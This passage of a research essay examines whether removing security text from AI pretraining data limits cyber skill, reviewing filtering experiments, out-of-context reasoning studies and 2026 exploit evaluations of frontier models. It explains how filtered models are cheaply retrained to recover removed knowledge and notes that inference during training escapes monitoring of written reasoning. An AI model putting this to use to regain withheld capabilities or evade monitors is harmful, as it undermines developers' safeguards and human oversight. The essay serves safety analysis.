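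Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to show this ability in cases that matter for safety, which would require much more complex reasoning. They had also built datasets that contained little except clues. Real pretraining data would mix the clues with many irrelevant documents, though the researchers note that its greater variety could also help.

### Larger models, and facts learned apart

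Follow-up results are mixed. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reversed the chatbot experiment by testing whether a model that had learned descriptions of invented chatbots could identify one from its behaviour. GPT-4o could do this for one of three chatbots, and the smaller GPT-4o mini for none. The paper conjectures that model size explains the difference, but one success in three is weak evidence for a trend.

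Researchers have more often studied whether models can combine facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned the separate facts perfectly. To encourage the models to connect them, the researchers also trained them on 450 worked cases that gave the combined answer, then tested them on 243 others. All four models did no better than chance when they had to immediately answer questions such as where Russ's spouse was born.

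The models succeeded when both facts had appeared in the same training document, when both were in the prompt, or when one was a real fact from pretraining. For example, a model fine-tuned to know that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. So a filter that leaves two obscure hints in separate documents may be fairly safe from this kind of inference, but one that leaves an obscure hint connected to common knowledge is less safe. The second case is probably the usual one in security, because most hints about flaws connect to programming facts that appear thousands of times in a coding model's training data.

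These results are hard to extrapolate for several reasons. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, tested simple relations that appeared only in the training data (if a < b and b < c, is a < c?) and found that performance changed with the complexity of the task. Most of the experiments also fine-tune a finished model, whereas filtering changes the pretraining data. Ye and colleagues trained models from scratch in 2025, but on symbolic data. According to Evans's summary, the models first memorised, then generalised to similar new cases, and only later to cases of a different kind. This suggests that a short fine-tuning run could miss an ability that longer training would produce. Evans co-authored the chatbot, city and two-hop papers, so much of the evidence comes from one overlapping group of researchers.

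### Reasoning at the time of use

When Balesni and colleagues let their models write out the steps, the models answered the same kind of question well. The models wrote that Russ is married to Hay, then that Hay was born in Showing, and gave the answer. Writing down the intermediate result puts both facts in the context window, where they are easy to combine. A model may therefore fail to infer something during training and still derive it when asked.

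A model can derive the flaw in the hotel's routine in this way. It needs only the code and knowledge of how copying works, and a filter cannot remove that knowledge without ruining a programming assistant.

Much of biology differs from security in that its facts have to be found by experiment. No person or current model can derive from the rules of chemistry whether a certain compound damages liver cells. Somebody had to expose cells to it and look. If a filter removes every report of the result, a model that reasons well may produce a plausible guess, but it can't confirm the guess by reasoning alone. The difference is one of degree, since researchers can compute some properties of molecules, and some security facts are as arbitrary as experimental results.

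Developers can read a model's written reasoning, so a company that runs the model on its own computers could use a safeguard classifier to detect reasoning that is heading towards an exploit. Inference during training leaves no such record, which is why Berglund and colleagues excluded written reasoning from their tests, and why Treutlein and colleagues describe knowledge inferred during training as difficult to monitor.

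### Checking a guess by running the code

A model with access to a computer can also test its conclusion. For the hotel's routine, it would build a record with a stated length of 20 bytes, run the program, and check the room number. If the number has changed, the guess was right. If not, another part of the program may reject long names, and the model can read that part next. The test takes less than a second, so a wrong guess wastes almost no time.

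This makes up for a good deal of missing knowledge. Suppose that a filtered model has only a 1% chance of guessing correctly on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance of success on one attempt. With p = 0.01, the probability is 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99% after 500. At one second each, 500 attempts take about eight minutes. If each attempt were a laboratory experiment that lasted a week, doing them one after another would take nearly ten years. Laboratories can run many experiments side by side, of course, but they need equipment and materials for each one.

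Running code can also produce knowledge that was never in the public texts. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) points out that published accounts of flaws usually omit the failed attempts, which a model needs in order to tell a promising sign from noise. The paper proposes to generate them by setting up deliberately vulnerable applications, running about 1,000 test cases against each, and keeping the confirmed results as training data. It comes from a group that trains its own security models this way and so has an interest in the method. The group began with a finished open model of 80 billion parameters, so its work doesn't show that a model could start from nothing. But the work suggests that somebody with enough computing power could replace part of what a filter removes without finding the original documents.

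### Where the argument from running code weakens

The formula gives zero if p is zero, however many attempts the model makes. Berglund and colleagues ran an experiment that shows the problem, although it had nothing to do with security. They trained a small model by reinforcement learning to write film reviews, with this reward:

reward = positivity of the review (0 to 1) + 10 if it is in German

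The prompt did not mention German. A model that had earlier read descriptions of the German-speaking Pangolin soon discovered the bonus, and after 500 training steps it wrote 88% of its reviews in German. The researchers trained a second model the same way but removed those descriptions, which made up less than a tenth of the data. It never tried German often enough to find the bonus, and its reward levelled off at 0.94, compared with about 9.2 for the first model. Removing the descriptions prevented the discovery even though the second model could have tried German any number of times without penalty.

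This is the best evidence for filtering among these results. It suggests that omission should work better for techniques that would not occur to a competent programmer than for mistakes that can be deduced from the code. If the chance of guessing an elaborate exploit technique is one in a million, 500 attempts raise it to only 0.05%. However, a real program returns more information than a single reward, such as where it crashed, so each attempt can improve the next guess. It is still unclear how much that helps with a technique the model has never seen.

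A test also needs a recognisable result. A crash is easy to detect, but a booking site can show one guest another guest's bill without producing any error. To identify that flaw, the model has to establish who was supposed to see the bill. For ordinary software, it can often infer this from the code or common sense. For an undocumented industrial controller, it may have neither the source code nor a copy to run, and would infer the designers' intentions correctly only by luck.

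A model cannot work out the catalogue number of a known flaw by reasoning or by running the program, because the number is arbitrary. Nor can it work out in these ways when the flaw was repaired or which groups have used it. It might rediscover the flaw in an old version of the program, but it would not know that anybody had found it before. The catalogue is public, though, so a model with web search can look up what the filter removed.

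Knowledge of real organisations is arbitrary and mostly unpublished. An intruder has to find out which software a company runs, which accounts have access to what, and who is watching. Tests on a cyber range only partly capture this. The US standards institute NIST evaluated Kimi K3, the predecessor of Moonshot's filtered model, and reports that it completed the range "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average. But that range has no active defenders. When defenders are present, a failed attempt may raise an alarm, so n, the number of attempts, is also small. With five attempts and a 1% chance of success on each, the intruder succeeds about 5% of the time.

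### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have left security text out of training and then measured how much of the missing knowledge the model could work out. Separate experiments have shown that models can infer simple hidden facts during training and that they can combine learned facts when they reason in writing. It is a conjecture that a model trained without security texts would recover the subject in these ways or by running code. The conjecture is reasonable for flaws like the missing length check but much weaker for elaborate exploits.

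The main experiments on filtering have used subjects other than cybersecurity. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text related to biological threats, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medical text. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) mentions cyber misuse as a motive but also tested on medicine, actively suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining. In its largest reported effect, a suppressed model with a billion parameters needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model that had only been filtered did. This measures how much text an adversary must supply for the model to relearn the subject, not what the model could do without any.

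Moonshot's comparison comes closest to testing whether a model can work out what its training data omits, because it involved security data. But the filtered model's 81.0%, reported by The Indian Express, is a single score, and three explanations would fit it. The model may have worked out the omitted content, it may have learned that content from documents the filter missed, or the test may mostly require ordinary programming skill.

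Researchers could separate these by testing a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one under different conditions: answering at once, reasoning in writing, running code, and with a reference text in the prompt. If the filtered model trailed by 0.8 in log-odds when answering at once but by only 0.2 when it could run code, running code would have closed three quarters of the gap. They would have to compare gaps because running code would help the unfiltered model too.

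Such a test would also have to ensure that the training data did not contain the answers. *MiST* (2026), which describes extra training to make models better at security, notes that security benchmarks often draw on the same public records as the training data. Its developers removed about 3.8% of their candidate training samples to avoid overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues addressed the same problem for general knowledge by excluding questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. In a security experiment, if even one write-up of a flaw remained in the training data, a model could recall the flaw and appear to have worked it out.

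## 2025 to 2026: what data filtering achieved in biology, and why security is harder to filter

Researchers have tested data filtering mainly in biology and medicine, where a model is less likely than in security to work out what it never read. The results are therefore best treated as an optimistic estimate of what filtering could do for security.

### How a filter works

A training collection can contain hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter has to use little computation on each one. The filter in *Deep Ignorance*, a paper by researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, therefore starts with a word list. A language model picked out about 6,000 terms from 24,453 scientific papers that Li and colleagues had gathered for unlearning biology. A program then searched every training document for these terms and let through those that contained fewer than two, which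 were about nine documents in ten.

A word list can't distinguish a paper on making a virus spread more easily from a news story that names the same virus. The researchers therefore trained a classifier, a small language model, on 198,184 documents labelled as hazardous or harmless. It gives each remaining document a probability of being hazardous. The developer deletes every document that scores above a chosen threshold and trains a new model from scratch on the rest. Running the classifier took about 0.83% as much computation as training that model.

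The choice of threshold trades one kind of error against another. Recall is the share of unwanted text that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed text that really was unwanted. A lower threshold deletes more, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. Researchers often combine the two in a single score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect filter has an F1 of 1. The score depends heavily on the test documents, so a filter that does well on a convenient test set may do much worse on the web.

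### Anthropic's 33%

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe an experiment at Anthropic on filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They compared several ways to identify such text, using test documents written by a language model. A large Claude model with written instructions did best, with an F1 of 0.96, but was too expensive to run on the whole collection. They instead used a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

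They then pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of documents in each. On weapons-related questions from WMDP, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above guessing, and the filter removed 2.9 of those points:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

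The 33% reduction was small in absolute terms because the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with. Each score has an uncertainty of 0.4 points, so if the two errors are independent, the reduction is 33% give or take five or six percentage points. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, science, code or prose at this threshold, and their results for mathematics were noisy.

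Chen and colleagues also tried a filter in which the large Claude model reviewed what the small classifier flagged. The model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter. They suspect the filter failed because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents on which the large Claude model had scored 0.96.

Anthropic did not go on to make filtering its main protection in this area. An employee who works on its safeguards later said that removing only the most directly relevant text had done little, and that removing enough to make a difference would probably have made the models much less useful for biology and chemistry. The employee gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the company tried.

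### Deep Ignorance

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* was more aggressive and worked better. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For the first 500 billion tokens, they filtered with the word list alone and deleted every document it caught, which was 8.4% of them. For the last 50 billion, a mid-training phase, they reused the word list alone for one model and combined it with the classifier for another. The word list alone deleted 9.4% of the mid-training documents, and the combination deleted about 5%.

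The researchers made two harder versions of the WMDP biology test, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard questions and the unfiltered model had only just passed 50%. For the first version, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the answer options alone. The filtered models did clearly worse on it than the unfiltered model, though not quite as badly as a model treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that, like RMU, disrupts a model's activations on dangerous text. For the second version, they had the model rate each answer separately so that it could not compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

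The model trained with the strictest filter scored slightly lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the other filtered model showed no notable loss. Because removing nearly a tenth of the documents did so little harm, the researchers concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

The filtered models also resisted relearning. The researchers fine-tuned them on the biology papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens counting both passes over the text. The filtered models improved but remained noticeably behind the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking wore off early in the same training. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, but it had no such effect on the filtered models.

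That is more than ten times the resistance of earlier methods, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such fine-tuning run would cost only about $50 in rented computing time. Full recovery would cost somewhat more, because the filtered models had not caught up by the end of the run. *Deep Ignorance* concedes that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. It suggests that a shortage of suitable text may be a greater obstacle. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on the WMDP questions and papers, and genuinely dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

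The filter did not stop a model from using text in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract and close to the unfiltered model with it. Circuit breaking did block this use of the prompt, so it complements filtering to that extent, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

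### Removing words instead of documents

Deleting whole documents also removes useful text that has nothing to do with the filtered subject. One article in the collection that Rathi and Radford used is about growing vegetables with very little water, and mentions in passing that the method avoids salmonella. A medical filter that works on whole documents must either delete the gardening advice or keep the reference to salmonella. Rathi and Radford instead labelled individual tokens. In the stricter version of their method, they replaced each medical token with a blank marker and did not train the model to predict it.

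They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, aiming to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, the closest subject. For the same loss of medical ability, removing individual tokens harmed biology less than removing whole documents. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss outside biology and medicine.

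To measure how the effect changes with size, Rathi and Radford estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, it would need about a thirtieth of the computation used to train the model with document filtering, and about one seven-thousandth of that used with token removal. The gap grew with model size for both methods. The figure of 7,000 should count as approximate, because it exceeds the whole range of computation over which they trained models, so it seems to come from extending a trend line.

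Labelling errors weakened the filter considerably. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped a small share of the labels, much of the slowdown disappeared. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold and deleting far more text, and a large enough model will learn most of what it needs from the harmless text that remains. But Rathi and Radford note that the more aggressive filters lowered performance in all areas.

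### Viral proteins, and training against a subject

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering in models that learn to predict hidden parts of proteins, which are chains of amino acids. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and left viral proteins out of the training data. One test measured how well each model's ranking of mutations by their effect on a protein correlated with laboratory measurements (1 would be a perfect correlation). In the 3-billion-parameter model, filtering lowered the correlation by 0.124 for viral proteins and left it practically unchanged for all others. In the small models, the loss was too small to be statistically significant.

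The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. The widest removed 42 times as many entries, but at 650 million parameters its effect on the model's predictions of viral sequences was only about 1.6 times as large.

Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. Fine-tuning on laboratory data about non-viral proteins, which the filter had never excluded, also recovered some of it. This raised the largest filtered model's viral correlation from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The same fine-tuning improved the unfiltered model too, so a difference remained. In security, the equivalent of the non-viral protein data would be ordinary coding tasks.

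In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi first filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of all tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they used the most medical of the removed documents for one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting that text. The ordinary steps preserved the model's other abilities, although biology suffered somewhat more than with filtering alone.

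At about a billion parameters, the filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens of medical articles to predict such articles as well as the unfiltered model did, while the suppressed model needed 2.09 million. At the smallest size, the suppressed model's advantage over the filtered one was only threefold, but the researchers used a milder setting for the largest model, so the sizes are not perfectly comparable. Two million tokens is still only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining, and every method tested failed within the limits the researchers set for the attack.

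Different measures of recovery probably explain much of why 0.10 million tokens was enough here when 300 million was not in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it predicted medical articles well, and a few articles teach a model a good deal about how such articles are written. *Deep Ignorance* required correct answers to questions about biology.

### How filtering can improve with scale and still fail

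Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work in *Deep Ignorance*, now has a less optimistic view of filtering than the one in the paper. In autumn 2026 he wrote that aggressive filtering might work for a time but would not hold up as models became more capable, and he worried that companies were treating it as a robust solution for open-weight models. His prediction seems to contradict the finding that filtering works better in larger models.

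The finding concerns the gap between a filtered model and an unfiltered one of the same size, and that gap can widen while both models improve. In the protein study, going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the unfiltered model's correlation on viral proteins by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071, so the filtered model still got better at predicting how viruses mutate.

In an invented example, filtering a small model's training data lowers its score on a test of dangerous skill from 40 to 30, and filtering a large model's data lowers its score from 90 to 60. Filtering is more effective on the large model, where it removes 30 points instead of 10. But if the skill becomes dangerous at a score of 50, filtering doesn't change whether either model is dangerous, because the small model is below 50 without it and the large one is still above 50 with it.

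The trend also looks less impressive when researchers measure the gap in performance rather than computation. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, filtering alone reduced performance on medical questions by about the same amount at a billion parameters as at 113 million. That is compatible with a growing slowdown, because a larger model needs more computation for each further improvement, so a constant gap in performance corresponds to a growing gap in computation.

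The evidence is even less clear on whether larger filtered models are harder to retrain. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more text to recover, both in absolute terms and as a share of pretraining. Rathi and Radford found that the share fell as models grew. In the *DETER* experiments, the amount needed after filtering alone stayed near 100,000 tokens at every model size.

O'Brien's point is about tools as well as model size. The models in these experiments had at most 6.9 billion parameters and worked without search engines or other tools. In 2025, *Deep Ignorance* argued that a search tool would make a filtered model only slightly more dangerous, since a person could search without the model. O'Brien now thinks this argument suited the chatbots of the time. He can program, yet he reports that agents help him enormously because they also do the work that comes after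 the reading. Rathi and Radford also allow that the benefit of scale could turn into a loss, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip past the filter or from examples in its prompt.

Both claims therefore seem right about different things. Within the range of sizes tested, filtering has more effect on larger models. This does not show that a filtered frontier model with tools will stay below any particular level of danger. The second point probably matters more in security, where a model can run code and look things up.

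### What a security filter would have to remove

Several groups have already built tools that recognise security text, but to collect it for training models to be good at security, not to remove it. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) describes a list of about 800 terms followed by a small classifier, which reached an F1 of 0.924. Rathi and Radford's classifier for medical documents scored 0.941. The comparison is rough because the test sets differ, but it suggests that security documents are not much harder to recognise than medical ones.

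The collectors did have trouble with words that have several meanings. A related list of 795 terms, in the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), includes "authentication", "encryption" and "vulnerability", and a handful of its terms were so general that they caused many false alarms. Rathi and Radford make the same point about "virus", which can be a medical or a computing term depending on the sentence. A classifier that reads the context can mostly tell which meaning is intended.

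Deciding which of the material found by the classifier to remove is harder. Write-ups of attacks are easy to filter because they use a distinctive vocabulary and few programmers need them.

Databases of known flaws are also easy to find, because each entry has a catalogue number in a fixed format. But these numbers appear throughout ordinary software documentation. The release notes for a library may list forty improvements and one fix for a numbered flaw. Deleting every document that contains such a number would remove much of a programming assistant's training data on versions and upgrades, while removing only the numbers would leave the descriptions of the flaws.

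Patches are harder to filter. Suppose somebody repairs the hotel's routine by adding the missing length check, and writes in the commit message (the note that accompanies a change to a shared program) "Fix wrong room number for long guest names". The message doesn't mention security. Programmers sometimes keep such notes vague on purpose, to avoid alerting attackers before users have installed the update. But the code before and after the change is a complete worked example of an overflow and its repair. A filter that read only the message would keep this example. To recognise the flaw in the code, a filter would need much of the skill that the model's developer is trying to leave out, and it would have to check every change in millions of projects.

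Even with a perfect filter, it would be unclear whether to remove security patches from the training data, because programmers need the information in them as much as attackers do.

Manuals pose the same problem on a smaller scale. The entry for a function that copies memory usually warns that the destination must be large enough. Token-level filtering could remove only that sentence and keep the rest of the page, but the model would then learn to use the function without learning its main danger. Lessons on memory safety consist almost entirely of such warnings. They explain why a program must not read past the end of a list or use memory it has already released, so removing them raises the 2023 objection about insecure code.

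*Deep Ignorance* offers a hypothesis that helps explain why security is harder to filter than biology. It notes that filtering works for scientific knowledge but not for toxic language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, and suggests that filtering works where the unwanted behaviour needs precise facts from a small subset of the documents. Elaborate exploit techniques fit that description fairly well, but noticing a missing length check does not, because ordinary code teaches it too.

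Replacing the deleted text would be awkward for the same reason. *Deep Ignorance* replaced the mid-training documents its filter removed with biology papers that the classifier had judged harmless, to keep the amount of science about the same. The natural substitute for deleted security text is more text about programming, which brings back part of what the filter removed.

An attacker also would not face the shortage of text that protects filtered biology models. *Primus* (2025) presents a collection of open datasets made for training language models in cybersecurity, which anyone could download to retrain a filtered model.

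### A filter applied to a trillion tokens

This example uses assumed numbers to illustrate the effect of an accurate filter. A collection has 1 trillion tokens, of which 5 billion (0.5%) are about security. The filter catches 95% of the security text and wrongly removes 2% of everything else.

security text left: 5 billion × 0.05 = 250 million tokens

harmless text lost: 995 billion × 0.02 = 19.9 billion tokens

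The filter deletes 24.65 billion tokens, but only 4.75 billion of them, about 19%, concern security. Its F1 on the real collection is 0.32. On a test set with equal amounts of security and other text, the same filter would have an F1 of 0.96, matching the best classifier in Anthropic's comparison. The scores differ because harmless text outnumbers security text 199 to 1 in the real collection, so even a small error rate on harmless text causes many mistaken deletions.

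Moving the threshold exchanges one problem for the other. The first and last rows of this table use equally invented error rates.

| Filter | Security text caught | Other text wrongly removed | Security tokens left | Harmless tokens lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.2% | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| As above | 95% | 2% | 250 million | 19.9 billion |
| Strict | 99% | 10% | 50 million | 99.5 billion |

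If the filter wrongly removes 2% of the harmless text, the errors will cluster in text that resembles security writing, such as instructions for building a login page, discussions of network protocols, and explanations of how programs manage memory. Losing 2% at random would hardly matter, and *Deep Ignorance* shows that a model can do without much more than that. But if the collection had 30 billion tokens of text resembling security writing and all the errors fell there, the filter would delete two thirds of it. The model would then be noticeably worse at tasks such as writing a login page, though general benchmarks might not show it.

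The remaining 250 million tokens are about as many as *Deep Ignorance* used for its biology fine-tuning. The model should learn less from them, because it trains on them once, scattered among a trillion others instead of concentrated in fine-tuning. It can still learn something from small remnants. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from the occasional French phrases in its English training documents.

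Current collections are also larger than a trillion tokens. Xiaomi pretrained its larger model on 30 trillion, and at the same percentages 7.5 billion tokens of security text would get through the filter. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* describes about 5 billion tokens of training data for a model meant to specialise in security. Those tokens were carefully selected, whereas the text that a filter misses would be whatever is hardest to recognise as security text, probably patches and passing remarks more than tutorials.

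The assumed share of 0.5% could be too high or too low, because it depends on what counts as security text. *Primus* scored the pages of FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, from 0 to 1 and set the cut-off at just 0.003, which yielded 15.3 billion tokens. A higher cut-off would have yielded fewer. The share is also growing. *RedSage* (2026) ran its own classifier over FineWeb and found that the proportion of security content rose steadily with the date the pages were collected.

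### What developers disclose

No one appears to have published a pretraining filter for cyber content along with a description of what it removes and a measurement of its effect on the model. Moonshot is publicly known to have removed cyber material from its mid-training data, but mid-training comes after pretraining.

Developers say little about their other filters. *Deep Ignorance*, published in 2025, surveyed documents from companies that had mentioned removing harmful content before training, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. It reported that none had given precise details of what they removed, how they found it, how much there was, or how they checked the result. Chen and colleagues' account, published the same month, gives several of these details for an experiment, but not for any released Claude model. EleutherAI attributes the companies' silence to fear of competitors and copyright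 lawsuits.

Developers of biological models have been more specific. Maiwald and colleagues note that the training data of Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. Its developers could state this rule in one line because biologists already classify viruses by the organisms they infect. Maiwald and colleagues likewise used a public taxonomy to identify viral proteins. Programmers have no comparable record of which code changes fixed security flaws, and many never knew they were fixing one.

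## Spring 2026: cyber skill reported as a result of general training

Leaving security text and tasks out of training can only work if cyber skill comes from them. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a case where this condition seems not to hold. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, turned flaws into working exploits far more often than its predecessors did. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that they "did not explicitly train" the model to have these capabilities. They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws.

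If they are right, a developer who never teaches a model to attack software may still produce that skill by building a better programming assistant.

### Crashes in five tiers

Anthropic regularly tests its models on about a thousand open-source projects from the OSS-Fuzz collection. A model gets one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, places where outside data can enter a program. Anthropic grades the worst crash the model can cause, from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control over what the program does next).

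| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 595 | a handful | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused just over twice as many of the milder crashes as the older models. The difference at the most severe level matters more, because neither older model ever took complete control of a program in this test.

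Another test used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Anthropic asked the models to write exploits for these flaws, with some of the browser's defences removed. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In 250 trials, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control 29 more times. However, according to Mythos Preview's system card, nearly every success relied on the same two flaws. Mythos Preview could exploit four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably. The increase from 2 to 181 therefore reflects greater reliability more than an ability to exploit a wider range of flaws.

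A model can also do well on known flaws by remembering what people have written about them. Carlini and colleagues saw this in a few Linux cases, where Mythos Preview referred to published walkthroughs. They therefore put more weight on previously unreported flaws. They say the model found thousands of serious ones, and that experts who reviewed 198 of its reports agreed exactly with its severity rating on 89% of them. Outsiders could check very little of this at the time, because maintainers had repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws.

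An unreported flaw cannot have been in the training data, but the knowledge that helped the model find it may well have been. Carlini and colleagues credit language models' "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs", along with their intelligence and thoroughness, and say that the model's exploits combine well-understood techniques in new ways. A strict filter would try to remove texts about those bugs and techniques, so the result doesn't show how good a model trained without them would have become at finding and exploiting flaws.

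One case suggests that Mythos Preview can go beyond published techniques. ExploitBench is Lee's set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview ran code of its choosing by exploiting 21 of them, and no other model tested in the same way did so with any. For one flaw, it carried out a plan that Lee and another specialist had discussed privately and dismissed as too complex. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that no public information existed on the technique. The model's training data presumably still covered the simpler techniques it built on.

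### AISI's results for two models

AISI soon found similar cyber skill in another company's model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, scored 52.4%. The Decoder reports that AISI sees cyber skill as increasingly a by-product of general progress in autonomy, reasoning and programming.

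The two models also looked similar on "The Last Ones", the 32-step cyber range, but the counts vary between publications. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 finished the range in one of ten attempts, The Decoder reports two, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports three. With only ten attempts, differences this small mean little. AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in six of ten attempts. The newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts, so the earlier comparison had understated Mythos Preview's ability.

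To measure progress over time, AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its narrower tasks, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months, counted from late 2024. The newer rate amounts to almost sixfold growth in a year, compared with almost threefold at the earlier rate.

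Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster trend. AISI can't tell by how much, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI had to limit each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because without the limit the models succeeded too often to measure.

AISI notes that its figure of 4.7 months is close to the 4.2 months it derives for general software tasks using results from METR, a research non-profit. One would expect this if cyber skill follows from programming skill, but also if companies had been adding security and coding practice to training at about the same time.

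OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), published in February, calls that model the first the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". OpenAI probably kept this training for GPT-5.5, which followed eleven weeks later, so GPT-5.5 is poor evidence that cyber skill arises as a by-product of general training.

### Better at exploiting, perhaps not much better at finding

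Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and separates the two skills. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them about exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

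Epoch found the evidence on vulnerability discovery much less clear, partly because no benchmark was both public and hard enough. It therefore counted the serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise looks like the effect of a much better model, but free access may also have contributed, since Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview under a programme to repair important software.

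Any model finds more flaws when it searches more. Carlini and colleagues found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a run that cost less than $50. But they made a thousand runs, at a total cost of nearly $20,000, and could not have known beforehand which one would succeed. An older model with the same budget might have found many flaws too.

A test on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, supports this suspicion. Several AI tools had already searched curl's code when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was better than the earlier tools. But curl is only one program, and it had been checked so heavily that perhaps few flaws were left to find. Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview clearly advanced exploit development, but that its gains in finding flaws may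 mostly be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 more at exploiting flaws than at reproducing them. On CyberGym, where the model has to reproduce a described flaw, Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview 83%, a gain of 0.88 in log-odds. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 exploited 15 of 898 flaws and Mythos Preview 157, a gain of 2.5. The second gain is uncertain because Opus 4.6 had only 15 successes, but it would still be larger than the CyberGym gain if Opus 4.6 had exploited 50.

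Any explanation of the jump therefore has to explain why exploit development improved. Opus 4.6 was already a strong programming model, yet in March 2026 Anthropic still described it as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. So for a while, a model could be very good at programming and nearly useless at writing exploits, even though no one had designed it that way.

### From a wrong room number to an overflow

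Transfer is improvement on one kind of task that comes from training on another. The hotel's routine shows how it could work here. Suppose the manager complains that guests with long names are sent to the wrong rooms. A programmer would enter a long name, note when the room number changes, trace the change to the line that copies the name, and add the missing length check.

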